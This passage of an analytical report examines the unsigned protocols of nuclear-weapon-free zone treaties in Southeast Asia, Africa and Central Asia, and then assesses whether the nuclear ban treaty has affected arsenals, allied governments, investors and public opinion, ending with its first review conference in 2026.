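They also point out that nobody has agreed where the economic zones in the South China Sea begin and end. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei have overlapping claims, and China claims most of the sea. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that much of China's claim had no legal basis, but China rejects the ruling. A power that signed the protocol would take on a duty without knowing exactly where it applied, and might seem to endorse one country's claim.

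But ASEAN had good reasons for extending the zone so far offshore. Much of the region is sea. A nuclear explosion 100 miles off Vietnam could contaminate fisheries and send fallout ashore even if the target was another power's submarine, and a promise not to attack members would not clearly forbid it. A narrower text could ban nuclear explosions anywhere in the zone without restricting launches. That would protect the region from most of what ASEAN fears and restrict the navies much less. A submarine could still draw enemy fire into the zone, but an enemy that had signed would break its promise if it fired back with a nuclear weapon.

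The United States also had smaller complaints. It thought the text was unclear about port calls by ships that might carry nuclear weapons, and it worried about its right to be heard in the bodies that would oversee the treaty. Negotiators could probably settle both points if they settled the one about the sea.

### The signing that ASEAN called off

In August 2011, officials from all five powers met their ASEAN counterparts to discuss the protocol for the first time in almost ten years. That November, ASEAN announced that the substance was settled, and the United States expected to sign in 2012. Cambodia, which chaired ASEAN that year, planned a signing ceremony in Phnom Penh in July.

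On 8 July 2012, with the powers' representatives about to arrive, ASEAN's foreign ministers postponed the signing ceremony. NTI records that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had reservations that the ministers wanted to review. ASEAN also postponed signing a separate memorandum with China, which had been due two days later. It hoped to complete everything at its November summit, but Russia, France and the United Kingdom did not sign then either.

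News reports at the time said that France wanted to preserve its right of self-defence and that Britain wanted room to respond to new threats. Both had attached conditions to their commitments in Latin America decades earlier, and ASEAN's ministers could see that those conditions were still in place. Any similar conditions they accepted would probably be permanent. But refusing them left ASEAN without a promise from any nuclear power, including China.

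ASEAN chose to postpone China's memorandum along with the rest because it wanted all five powers to sign together, to avoid seeming to favour one over another. This meant that none could sign until the least willing power was ready. ASEAN followed this policy until July 2023, when its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting powers sign one at a time.

### Which powers are blocking the protocol

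Sources differ on which states are responsible for the lack of signatures. NTI's overview attributes it largely to American and French objections. ASEAN's account, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, attributes it to declarations and reservations submitted by Russia, France and the United Kingdom, and does not list the United States.

The sources mostly describe different stages of the dispute. After 1995, the United States and France led objections to the treaty's text, especially over the economic zones and how absolute the promise should be. After November 2011, the dispute was about the reservations each power would attach to its signature. NTI's entries for 2012 show the change, naming four powers with reservations in July but only three that failed to sign as expected in November, the same three that ASEAN names.

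The United States had probably become more willing to sign by then. In October 2012 an American ambassador told the UN that her government was working for all five powers to sign as soon as possible. Thomas Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, urged the same in 2014. France first objected to the text and then wanted a reservation.

ASEAN's account still lists the economic zones, the passage of nuclear-powered ships and the ban on firing from the zone among the powers' reasons for not signing, which is odd if the two sides had settled the substance in 2011. Either the settlement broke down, or some powers meant to revive the old objections as reservations. The drafts would show which, but governments have not published them.

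### China's pledge

On 10 July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, told reporters that China had committed to signing "without reservation" and would do so as soon as the documents were ready, according to TRT World. Hamzah (2025), in *ASEAN Welcomes Any Individual Nuclear Weapon States To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty*, adds that Mohamad had earlier said Russia was ready to sign and the United States was still reviewing the treaty.

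Mohamad mentioned signing without reservation only for China, so Russia may be ready to sign but still want to attach the conditions that ASEAN complains about. The American review could be a real reassessment or a polite way to avoid acting. The United States had been close to signing 13 years earlier.

By May 2026 ASEAN had made its policy of separate signatures more definite. In the chair's statement from its Cebu summit, ASEAN (2026) invited any power willing to do so without reservations to sign and ratify, provided it first gave a formal written assurance. The statement also encouraged ASEAN's experts to meet the powers' experts and look for ways to narrow their differences. The treaty's commission, made up of ASEAN's foreign ministers, met in Manila on 20 July, according to *Myanmar delegation led by Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Myanmar's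 Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

ASEAN's next summit closed in Manila on 17 November 2026. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) covers trade and the handover of the chair to Singapore but does not mention the zone. Xinhua, China's state news agency, would almost certainly have reported a Chinese signature, so China had almost certainly not signed 16 months after Mohamad announced its pledge.

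China has diplomatic reasons to sign first. In *Positions and views of the Government of China on Comprehensive Study* (2025), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs offers to take the lead in signing and says that the AUKUS submarine plan damages ASEAN's efforts to establish its zone. A Chinese signature would make the other four powers look obstructive in a region where China and the United States compete for influence.

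On paper, China would also give up more than the others. The promise has no exception for retaliation, so a Chinese submarine could not lawfully fire back from the Philippines' economic zone even after a nuclear attack on China. But China could say that the disputed waters are Chinese and were never part of the zone. Diplomats generally understood the 2012 memorandum as a way to protect China's maritime claims. If China's written assurance does the same, it will in effect be a reservation. Its wording could also explain some of the delay, because Vietnam and the Philippines would have to accept it.

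A Chinese signature would still be worth having because China is the nuclear power most likely to clash with Southeast Asian states, and its promise would cover their cities regardless of how it treated the sea. However, it would not restrict American or Russian weapons, and the other powers might feel less pressure to compromise once ASEAN had given up on getting all five to sign together.

### Africa after South Africa's bomb

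African governments first called for a nuclear-free continent in 1964, after France had tested in the Sahara. South Africa was the main obstacle for most of the next three decades. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, and its neighbours had little hope of a zone while the apartheid government kept the option of having them. President F. W. de Klerk had the weapons dismantled, took the country into the NPT in 1991 and told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

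Negotiators completed the African treaty in 1995 and named it after Pelindaba, the site near Pretoria where South Africa had its nuclear research centre. It opened for signature in Cairo on 11 April 1996. Article 6 requires any member that made a nuclear device before the treaty took effect to declare it, dismantle it and let the IAEA verify the work. South Africa had already done this, so the clause did not lead to any further disarmament. But the treaty makes it harder for a later government to restart a weapons programme, which matters because South Africa still has bomb-grade uranium, under IAEA safeguards.

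Unlike the Latin American treaty, the African one also bans armed attacks on nuclear installations and research on nuclear explosives. It needed 28 ratifications and took effect only in July 2009. Egypt, which hosted the signing, has not ratified it, largely because of Israel's arsenal and the stalled proposal for a Middle East zone.

The powers promise in Protocol I not to use nuclear weapons against the members, and in Protocol II not to test them in the zone. Protocol III is for outside countries with territory in the zone, which under the treaty means France and Spain. Britain also governs territory inside the zone shown on the treaty's map, and this has caused the longest argument.

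### Diego Garcia

Diego Garcia is the largest island of the Chagos Archipelago, in the middle of the Indian Ocean. Britain separated the archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants so that the United States could build a base. American long-range bombers use the base, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that the United States stores nuclear weapons there, but it would not disclose their presence if it did.

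The map attached to the Treaty of Pelindaba includes the Chagos Archipelago, with a note that this does not prejudge who owns it. African governments could not easily have left out islands that Mauritius claimed. When Britain signed the protocols in 1996, it declared that it did not accept the islands' inclusion in the zone without its consent. The United States took the same view and said that the treaty did not apply to American or British activities there.

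Russia, in turn, waited until November 1996 to sign and declared that it would not regard the islands as covered by its promise while a nuclear power had a base there and considered itself free of the treaty's obligations. This is a fair objection about reciprocity, because a Russian government would not want to have promised not to attack Diego Garcia if American aircraft can use it for a nuclear mission.

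The sovereignty dispute has since moved in Mauritius's favour. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had separated the islands from Mauritius unlawfully and should end its administration of them. On 22 May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed an agreement that recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the whole archipelago. Britain would keep control of the base for 99 years and pay an average of about £100 million a year. The agreement takes effect only after both countries ratify it. President Trump called it "an act of great stupidity" in January 2026, which made its future less certain.

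The agreement to return Diego Garcia to Mauritius and lease it back would undermine Britain's legal argument that the island is outside the African zone. Mauritius is a party to the Treaty of Pelindaba and would have to prevent anyone from stationing nuclear weapons on its territory, including the leased island. Britain has promised in Protocol I not to contribute to a breach by a member, so it could hardly allow the United States to stockpile nuclear bombs there.

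This need not close the base or even ban a nuclear-armed bomber from landing. Pelindaba lets each member decide whether to allow visits, so Mauritius could permit them, and Britain would expect the lease to protect the base's operations. The main dispute would then be about when repeated visits become stationing, as in northern Australia. The United States would legally lose a storage site that it may never have used, though its military planners may still prefer to keep the option.

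### What the Senate has not voted on

The United States signed the African protocols on the day they opened for signature, but Robert Bell, an official at the National Security Council, said that Protocol I would not limit American options if a member of the zone attacked with weapons of mass destruction. He had countries like Libya in mind. American intelligence believed that Libya was building an underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhuna, and that same month a Pentagon official suggested that a new nuclear bomb could destroy the plant. The Pentagon later withdrew the idea.

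The case shows how a promise not to use nuclear weapons could weaken a nuclear power's ability to deter chemical and biological attacks. In 1996 the United States was giving up its chemical weapons and had already renounced biological ones, so officials wanted an enemy who might use either to worry about a nuclear response. Most of them probably did not expect to carry out such a threat, but a ratified promise would have made the threat less believable.

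American policy changed in 2010, when the Obama administration declared that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states that belonged to the NPT and met their non-proliferation obligations. It reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became much more dangerous. The pledge covered nearly everything in the African protocol. When President Obama sent the African and South Pacific protocols to the Senate in May 2011, he said they would require no change in American law, policy or practice.

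Ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has never voted on the protocols. Some senators had a substantive objection: in a crisis, a president can revise a declared policy more easily than he can set aside a treaty. The zones' members want a treaty for the same reason. Inertia explains the lack of a vote at least as much as this objection does. Few American voters care about the African zone, and a president would have to spend time and favours winning votes for a promise he had already made by other means.

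### Central Asia and the treaty with Russia

Kazakhstan became independent in 1991 with more than a thousand Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, along with the Semipalatinsk test site, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 tests. The last warheads left for Russia in 1995. On 8 September 2006 Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia. They signed it in Semey, the city nearest the test site.

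*20 years old* (Hall, 2026) describes how members of the Central Asian zone renounce even research on nuclear weapons and may not let other states dispose of radioactive waste on their territory. The zone has no ocean coast, so it avoids the dispute over submarines. The argument has instead been about article 12, which preserves members' rights and duties under earlier treaties.

The relevant earlier treaty was the Collective Security Treaty, which Russia and several Central Asian states signed in Tashkent in 1992. Its article 4 requires members to give one another all necessary help, including military help, against aggression. The United States, Britain and France feared that Russia could use this obligation to bring nuclear weapons into the zone during a crisis and claim that article 12 allowed it.

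Nothing in the Tashkent treaty requires a member to host nuclear weapons, so a Central Asian government could refuse them without breaking it. Article 12 of the zone treaty also obliges its members to take all necessary measures to carry out that treaty's purposes. But the Tashkent treaty's commitment to "all necessary" help is broad, and a government that depended on Russian troops might not be free to insist that it excludes hosting nuclear weapons.

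The Western worry has looked more reasonable since Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, which belongs to the same alliance. The announcement showed that Russia was willing to station weapons with an ally, something it had criticised the United States for doing. It did not test article 12, because Belarus is not in a zone.

Kazakhstan has since joined the prohibition treaty, which closes most of the gap that article 12 of the Central Asian zone treaty left in its obligations. The prohibition treaty bans hosting nuclear weapons without exception, and its article 18 preserves earlier agreements only where they are consistent with it. Tajikistan has not joined and has a large Russian military base, so article 12 still matters there.

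The three Western powers also complained that the Central Asian governments had not consulted them enough during the drafting, although the UN's guidelines recommend consultation. The complaint had some merit, but outsiders could also use consultation to delay a treaty between neighbours.

All five powers signed the protocol in New York on 6 May 2014, seven weeks after Russia annexed Crimea. The wording of article 12 had not changed since 2006. The main change was in Western policy, especially the American declaration of 2010, which made the promise easier to give. Britain, China, France and Russia had all ratified by the end of 2015. Obama sent the protocol to the Senate in April 2015, but Hall notes that the United States had still not ratified it by the treaty's 20th anniversary in September 2026.

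### What a missing promise costs

The Treaty of Bangkok has bound its members since 1997, although no nuclear-weapon state has signed its protocol. No member is known to have built or hosted a nuclear weapon. ASEAN has also continued to enlarge the zone, drawing up an addendum so that Timor-Leste could join, and NTI now lists 11 ratifications. An unsigned protocol therefore does little to weaken the part of a zone that its members control.

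The members lack a legal promise from the powers, but they do have national statements, including China's unconditional one and the American policy of 2010, which later administrations largely kept. Under the World Court's ruling on French testing, some of these statements might be binding. However, governments usually present them as policy, and a new president can change a policy without explaining the change to a treaty's members.

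The difference between signing and ratifying matters less than the table might suggest. If the United States tested a bomb in Africa, it would probably breach its duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In Southeast Asia it has not accepted even that duty. A signature alone less clearly forbids a nuclear threat, and after 30 years a government could argue that it no longer intends to ratify, though it should say so formally.

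Holding out may also do political harm. Samuel and colleagues list unresolved protocol questions among the growing strains on the zones. Governments considering a new zone can see that ASEAN did its part and got nothing from the powers in return. But it would be hard to show that this has stopped any zone from forming, because the regions without one face more serious obstacles, such as a neighbour with nuclear weapons.

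### Whether a promise with reservations is better than none

How much a reservation helps the power that makes it, and how much it weakens the zone, depends on when it applies. In a war over Taiwan, for example, American aircraft might fly from bases in the Philippines. An unconditional Chinese promise would still protect the Philippines from nuclear attack, but one that lapsed when a member joined a nuclear power in an attack would let China argue that the Philippines had lost its protection. A general exception for self-defence, like the one France kept in Latin America, would be even looser.

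Reservations tend to remove a country's protection when it is most likely to need it. The powers make the serious argument that a state should not be able to help one nuclear power attack another and then claim immunity. Without such a condition, the attacker's ally would have both a nuclear-armed partner and a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against it. China accepts that risk in its declared policy, but few of its enemies' allies, apart from the Philippines, Thailand and Australia, belong to zones it has promised to respect.

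A power's promise to a zone member with a narrow exception for aggression still covers threats in peacetime, disputes over fishing grounds or islands, and wars in which the member is plainly the victim. A power that wanted to use the exception would also have to explain publicly why it applied. A promise with France's broader wording about self-defence adds much less to France's existing national statements, though it would be harder to withdraw than they are.

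Neither kind of promise stops a government that has decided to break it. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine and Kazakhstan similar assurances about their borders and about nuclear attack when the two countries agreed to give up Soviet nuclear weapons. Russia has since broken its promise to Ukraine about borders and made repeated nuclear threats during the war, but it has not used a nuclear weapon. Nobody can tell how much its promise about nuclear attack contributed to that, since Russia had many other reasons for restraint.

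ASEAN could reasonably accept a narrow condition about aggression while still refusing a general exception for self-defence. That would probably bring it closer to Britain and Russia than to France. ASEAN would have to drop its demand for signatures without reservations, but in return it might get a binding promise that covers most of the situations its members are likely to face. The dispute over launches from the economic zones would need a separate settlement, because a reservation that excluded the sea from the promise would leave ASEAN with little more than the Latin American text it set out to improve on.

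## Whether the ban has changed what nuclear-armed states and their allies do

The nuclear-armed states have more usable warheads now than when governments adopted the prohibition treaty in 2017, and several of their allies have stopped sending observers to its meetings. Supporters expect the legal ban to create disapproval that then influences allies, lenders and voters. Although they can argue that stigma takes decades to work, some of those effects should be visible by now. The treaty seems to have influenced a few allied governments and investors before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but much of that influence has since disappeared.

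### More warheads since 2017

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, 144 fewer than a year earlier. The total fell only because Russia and the United States dismantled retired warheads, while the number available for use kept rising.

That usable stock was at its lowest in 2017, the year the treaty was adopted, at 9,272 warheads. It has grown every year since, by a total of 473 warheads, or about 5 per cent. In early 2026, about 4,012 warheads were ready to fire, on missiles, on submarines or at bomber bases, 108 more than a year earlier.

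China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all enlarged their arsenals in 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Israel did not, but this is weak evidence that stigma restrains democracies, because India is also a democracy and Britain and France have made plans that allow for larger arsenals. In March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having earlier planned to reduce it to 180. France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads for the first time in decades. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and some of its bombers with models meant to serve for decades.

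Until it expired in February 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty was already failing before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The ban's members were not parties to New START and had no means of saving it.

No nuclear-armed government has publicly said that it cut, delayed or cancelled a weapon because of the ban treaty. Even so, arsenals might have grown faster without it.

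### Nuclear threats since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. At their first meeting, in Vienna that June, the ban's members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", whatever the circumstances.

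In November 2022 the G20, a group of large economies, declared at its summit in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". Six nuclear-armed states, including Russia, belong to the G20, and all of them accepted the sentence. The group repeated it in New Delhi the next year. Campaigners saw their own language being adopted by a forum that the nuclear powers dominate.

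They may be right about the language, but the G20 had a more immediate reason to speak. Putin had made another threat in September, adding that he was not bluffing, and China and India had both shown unease. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that December that the concerns raised by Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi were affecting the Russians. If so, disapproval helped restrain a nuclear power. But it came from two countries that Russia needed as customers, and both have nuclear weapons and reject the ban.

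The G20's sentence also did not change deterrence policy. All six nuclear-armed members kept doctrines that depend on being ready to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Russia expanded the circumstances in which it might use them to include a conventional attack by a country backed by a nuclear power.

Even organisations that favour the ban describe recent threats differently. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement told the NPT's 2026 review conference that governments had made explicit and implicit nuclear threats. The Monitor, which interprets the treaty's ban on threats narrowly, found none in 2025. Both could be correct, but it will be hard to stigmatise threats if the ban's supporters cannot agree on what counts as one.

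It would help to know what other countries do after a nuclear threat. *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced that preliminary results from a project on this question would be presented at the ban's review conference. Condemnations by the treaty's members would be weak evidence for the stigma theory, since most members already opposed nuclear weapons. It would be much stronger evidence if a government outside the treaty cut trade or cooperation with a friendly state because that state had made a nuclear threat.

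### The allies who came and went

States outside the treaty may attend its meetings as observers. They can speak and submit papers but cannot vote, and attending does not commit them to anything. Observing is therefore a sensitive test of the theory, because even mild pressure at home could be enough to get an ally to attend.

| Umbrella state | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Observed | Observed | Absent | Absent |
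| Norway | Observed | Observed | Absent | Absent at the opening |
| Belgium | Observed | Observed | Absent | Not established |
| Netherlands | Observed | Absent | Absent | Not established |
| Australia | Observed | Observed | Observed | Not established |
| Japan | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Campaigners and sympathetic political parties briefly changed what two NATO governments did. New coalition governments in Germany and Norway promised in late 2021 to observe the first meeting of the treaty's members, and they kept the promise after Russia invaded Ukraine, although the United States had discouraged its allies from going.

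But the governments changed very little else. In March 2022, three months before its diplomats went to Vienna, Germany decided to buy American F-35 aircraft so that it would still be able to deliver American nuclear bombs in a war. Norway said in its statement at the 2023 meeting that attending was not a step towards joining the treaty and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence (Teige 2026, *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*).

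Norway sent no observers in 2025. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, later said he had kept them away because of heightened threats and the need for unity in NATO. In October 2026 he still defended the value of being present where governments discuss disarmament. On 25 November he told parliament that the government had not decided whether to attend that year's conference. Five days later, Norwegian campaigners in New York reported that no Norwegian delegation was in the room when it opened.

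Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil* reports that Germany would not take part in the conference on the ban. The foreign ministry said the ban conflicts with German security interests and NATO obligations, and that Russia's war had shown nuclear deterrence to be indispensable. ICAN and 37 other groups had written to the foreign minister on 18 November asking him to send observers.

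Japan again stayed away from the treaty's review conference, according to *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had repeated her caution about the treaty a month earlier (*PM Takaichi Reiterates Cautious Stance toward Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 2026). Since 1967, Japan has had three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or let them into the country. Takaichi has argued that the third is hard to reconcile with American protection. Dropping it would move Japan, which has not joined the treaty, further from the ban.

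The Monitor finds that many other umbrella states have taken on more nuclear work since 2022, including larger roles in strike exercises and conventional support for nuclear operations. Several that do not host nuclear weapons have debated whether to start.

None of the 33 umbrella states has joined the treaty. The newest members come from elsewhere. Shetty (2025), in *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, records that Ghana ratified and Kyrgyzstan signed on the same day in September 2025. Both already belonged to regional zones. (The Monitor counts 44 states as opponents of the treaty. The figure of 47 in NTN24's report on it is probably a slip, since 47 is the number of states the Monitor counts in Europe.)

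Fear of Russia explains this retreat better than any loss of interest in disarmament, because the governments cite it as their reason and the timing fits. This supports fairly well the nuclear powers' argument that states disarm when threats recede. Supporters of the ban can claim that its pressure would return in calmer times, and the events of 2021 partly support this. But if the stigma weakens whenever a threat appears, it will be weakest when governments are most tempted to rely on nuclear weapons.

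### Banks and pension funds

PAX and ICAN publish regular surveys of who finances the companies that make nuclear weapons. *Untenable Investments* (2024) found 287 financial institutions with substantial loans to these companies or holdings in them, and *At Great Cost* (2025) found 260. But the value of investors' shares and bonds in the companies rose from $477 billion to more than $510 billion, partly because war in Europe had raised the price of arms companies' shares.

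A few decisions can be tied to the treaty. In January 2018 ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for public employees, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of tobacco and nuclear weapons, together worth about €3.3 billion. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a global treaty aimed to eliminate it. The ban had been adopted six months earlier, and the Netherlands had voted against it. This is the clearest known case of the treaty affecting investment in a country that has not joined it.

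Other exclusions have older causes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest investors in the world, began excluding companies that make key parts of nuclear weapons in the mid-2000s, more than ten years before the ban. Campaigners who credit the treaty with every such policy therefore overstate its effect.

Some investors have also reversed course. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German asset manager, relaxed the rules for many of its sustainable funds so that they could invest in arms makers, including those that supply nuclear weapons "within" the NPT, meaning weapons for the five nuclear-armed states that treaty recognises. Allianz evidently still used the NPT, rather than the TPNW, to decide which nuclear weapons were acceptable.

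European rules have moved the same way. In June 2025 the European Commission set out to narrow the list of weapons that disqualify a company from certain sustainable investment products, by tying it to treaties that most EU members have joined. The narrower list covers landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons, because only three EU members (Austria, Ireland and Malta) have joined the ban. Fund managers who want a legal reason to exclude nuclear weapons now have less support from EU rules.

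Divestment would affect an arsenal only if it made the weapons more expensive or slower to build, and no published study has found that it has done so. That would be hard to achieve because the main customers are governments, which pay contractors as work proceeds and can cover higher borrowing costs in the price. Divestment could still matter for a smaller supplier that depends on a few banks, or in a country where most lenders refused loans at the same time.

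### What surveys can show about the ban

Opinion polls usually find that people like the idea of a nuclear ban. Survey experiments are more useful because they show how firmly people hold that opinion. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers.

Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020). About 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, about 18 per cent were opposed, and the rest were undecided. Official arguments against the treaty could lower support but did not produce a majority against joining. Japanese governments have nonetheless stayed out with little political damage, which suggests that few voters choose a party based on this issue.

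The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 1,219 Americans, published as *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). Most Americans favoured nuclear disarmament in principle, but criticism of the treaty reduced their support for it, and so did hearing that other people opposed it. A president could probably turn the public against the ban easily, at least while few people know much about it.

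Support for the treaty in European polls depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* (2021), Michal Onderco and colleagues found that many Dutch people wanted their country to join together with allies or nuclear-armed states, but far fewer wanted it to join alone. The Dutch government faces the choice of joining alone, so the usual polls, which ask only whether the country should join, overstate the pressure on it.

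Public opinion can also change quickly. In a 2022 poll by Infratest dimap for German public television, 52 per cent of Germans wanted American nuclear weapons to stay in the country, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. No campaign for or against the ban has changed opinion by nearly as much.

The stigma theory also depends on people recoiling from the weapons themselves. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this with about 750 Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They described a plan to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria and varied how likely nuclear and conventional weapons were to succeed, while keeping the expected deaths the same.

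| Chance of success, nuclear strike | Chance of success, conventional strike | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 90% | 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 45% | 51% |

Most respondents avoided the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, but many dropped their objection once it worked better. A taboo in Tannenwald's sense should depend less on military usefulness. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later found a similar readiness to support nuclear use in Britain, France and Israel. However, survey respondents know that nobody will die, and they hear none of the arguments that would surround a real decision.

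The American study came before the ban, so it can't show whether the treaty has changed anyone's mind, but it can serve as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the Syrian scenario, tell half the respondents that most of the world's states have signed a treaty outlawing nuclear weapons, and see whether fewer of them choose the nuclear strike. If hearing about the treaty made little difference, it would be hard to believe that the treaty restrains the wider public, most of whom haven't heard of it.

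### The first review conference

The review conference of 30 November to 4 December 2026 was meant to produce a blueprint for the treaty's next five years, according to the UN News report *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (allAfrica, 2026). The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, told delegates it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them, by design or by accident.

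WPXI reports that almost 150 countries attended the treaty's first review conference, but that total counts every party and signatory as present, and small governments often miss UN meetings. Báo Mới's *Khai mạc Hội nghị Kiểm điểm lần thứ nhất*, a Vietnamese report on the opening, gives more than 100, which is probably the safer figure. Either number is a respectable turnout, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so no country there had nuclear weapons to give up.

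The final declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It described an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in security doctrines as imperative, and asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of the weapons as they adopt AI. It also promised dialogue with states outside the treaty. That dialogue will be difficult to start with governments whose defence policy the declaration rejects, though a milder text is unlikely to have brought them to the conference in New York.

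Delegations also called for progress on a system to verify disarmament. Vietnam wanted treaty members to recruit new ones through the regional zones, VietnamPlus reports. That is sensible because states in these zones have already agreed not to own or host nuclear weapons, so they would give up little by joining. Recruiting them would add members to the treaty without affecting any alliance.

In their most practical decision, members agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments, charities and others who offer help. This could be useful to a country such as Kiribati, which has a duty under the treaty to look after its test victims but little money to do so, although the programme relies entirely on voluntary offers.

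A trust fund would have given it money of its own. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Khotcholava, 2026), a UNIDIR study from that June, had set out ways to run one, and a report prepared for the conference recommended setting it up with voluntary contributions while a committee worked out the rules. The members put the decision off and promised to keep working towards it. Their caution is understandable, because the countries that carried out nearly all the tests are outside the treaty, and a fund would at first depend on mostly poorer states to pay for damage done by richer ones.

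### Did the conference move Britain and France?

ICAN's Melissa Parke claims that the conference influenced Britain's test-veterans inquiry and France's wider compensation law. The dates lend this some support, since Britain announced its inquiry six days before the conference opened and the French parliament passed its law on the second day.

The French law had been in progress for much longer. It came out of a parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2025, and Mereana Reid Arbelot, a deputy from French Polynesia, had worked on the issue for three years. The National Assembly first passed the bill unanimously on 29 January 2026, according to Tahiti Infos' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Arbelot pour faciliter l'indemnisation des victimes* (2026). The Senate passed an amended version on 28 May by 342 votes to none, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le Sénat adopte à l'unanimité la proposition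 de loi Arbelot* (2026). The process was therefore nearly complete before the final vote on 1 December.

The French government's behaviour is even harder to fit to Parke's claim. It had supported the bill in January. In the week before the final vote, just as the conference was about to open, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, announced that she wanted to narrow it. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* lists what she was after:

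- officials would again be able to dispute that a claimant had been exposed to radiation;
- in Polynesia, only people from areas with "significant" fallout would benefit;
- relatives would have less right to compensation.

Vautrin put the cost at €2.3 billion over ten years, while the bill's two sponsors said this was a maximum over 15 to 20 years. Deputies rejected her attempt to restrict the area and passed the bill by 203 votes to none, with 99 abstentions, mostly from the far right. The government's attempt to narrow the bill would have displeased the delegates in New York that week. Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the vote: a presidential election was approaching and parliament was in no mood to help the government.

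The law itself is a gain for the victims. Until now, even if a claimant met the conditions on place, dates and illness, the compensation committee could reject the claim by showing that the tests had given them a dose below one millisievert a year. In 2025 it recognised only 45 per cent of the claimants who met those conditions, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français*. The new law abolishes the dose threshold and gives people with rejected claims six years to reapply. For the period of atmospheric testing, it covers all of French Polynesia, but only people who spent at least six months there. Algérie360's *Essais nucléaires au Sahara* (2026) notes that the law still had to be promulgated before it could take effect, and that it dropped two measures sought for Algeria.

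It is harder to judge whether the ban influenced Britain's inquiry, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, could choose the date. He announced the inquiry on 24 November, to be chaired by Bishop James Jones. Jones had led the panel that uncovered the truth about the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, and Burnham had campaigned for the victims' families. 10 Downing Street's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* attributes the decision to the veterans and their campaigners.

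Campaigners for the UK's nuclear test veterans date their fight from 1984. The veterans lost in the Supreme Court in 2012, when about 1,000 of them were suing the Ministry of Defence, and in 2019 the Labour Party promised each survivor £50,000 but later dropped the offer, according to The Week's *Last hopes for justice for UK's nuclear test veterans*. The campaign won them a medal in 2022.

The pressure then increased sharply in September 2026. WPXI's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry* reports that Tobias Ellwood, a former defence minister, admitted he had "inadvertently misled" Parliament in 2018 about whether the ministry had information on the veterans' blood tests. Time was also short for reasons unrelated to the UN. The Straits Times' *UK government launches probe into decades-long nuclear tests* reports that the surviving veterans are 88 on average and that the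 panel is to publish an interim report by October 2027, the 75th anniversary of Britain's first test. The new prime minister had long backed the campaign, so he had reason to act quickly even without pressure from the ban's members.

Parke's claim is therefore very probably wrong about France and unproven for Britain. The conference may have affected the choice of day in London, and a dated official paper mentioning it would be enough to show this. The broader humanitarian campaign may also have made test victims harder to ignore in both countries over many years, a more believable but much vaguer claim.

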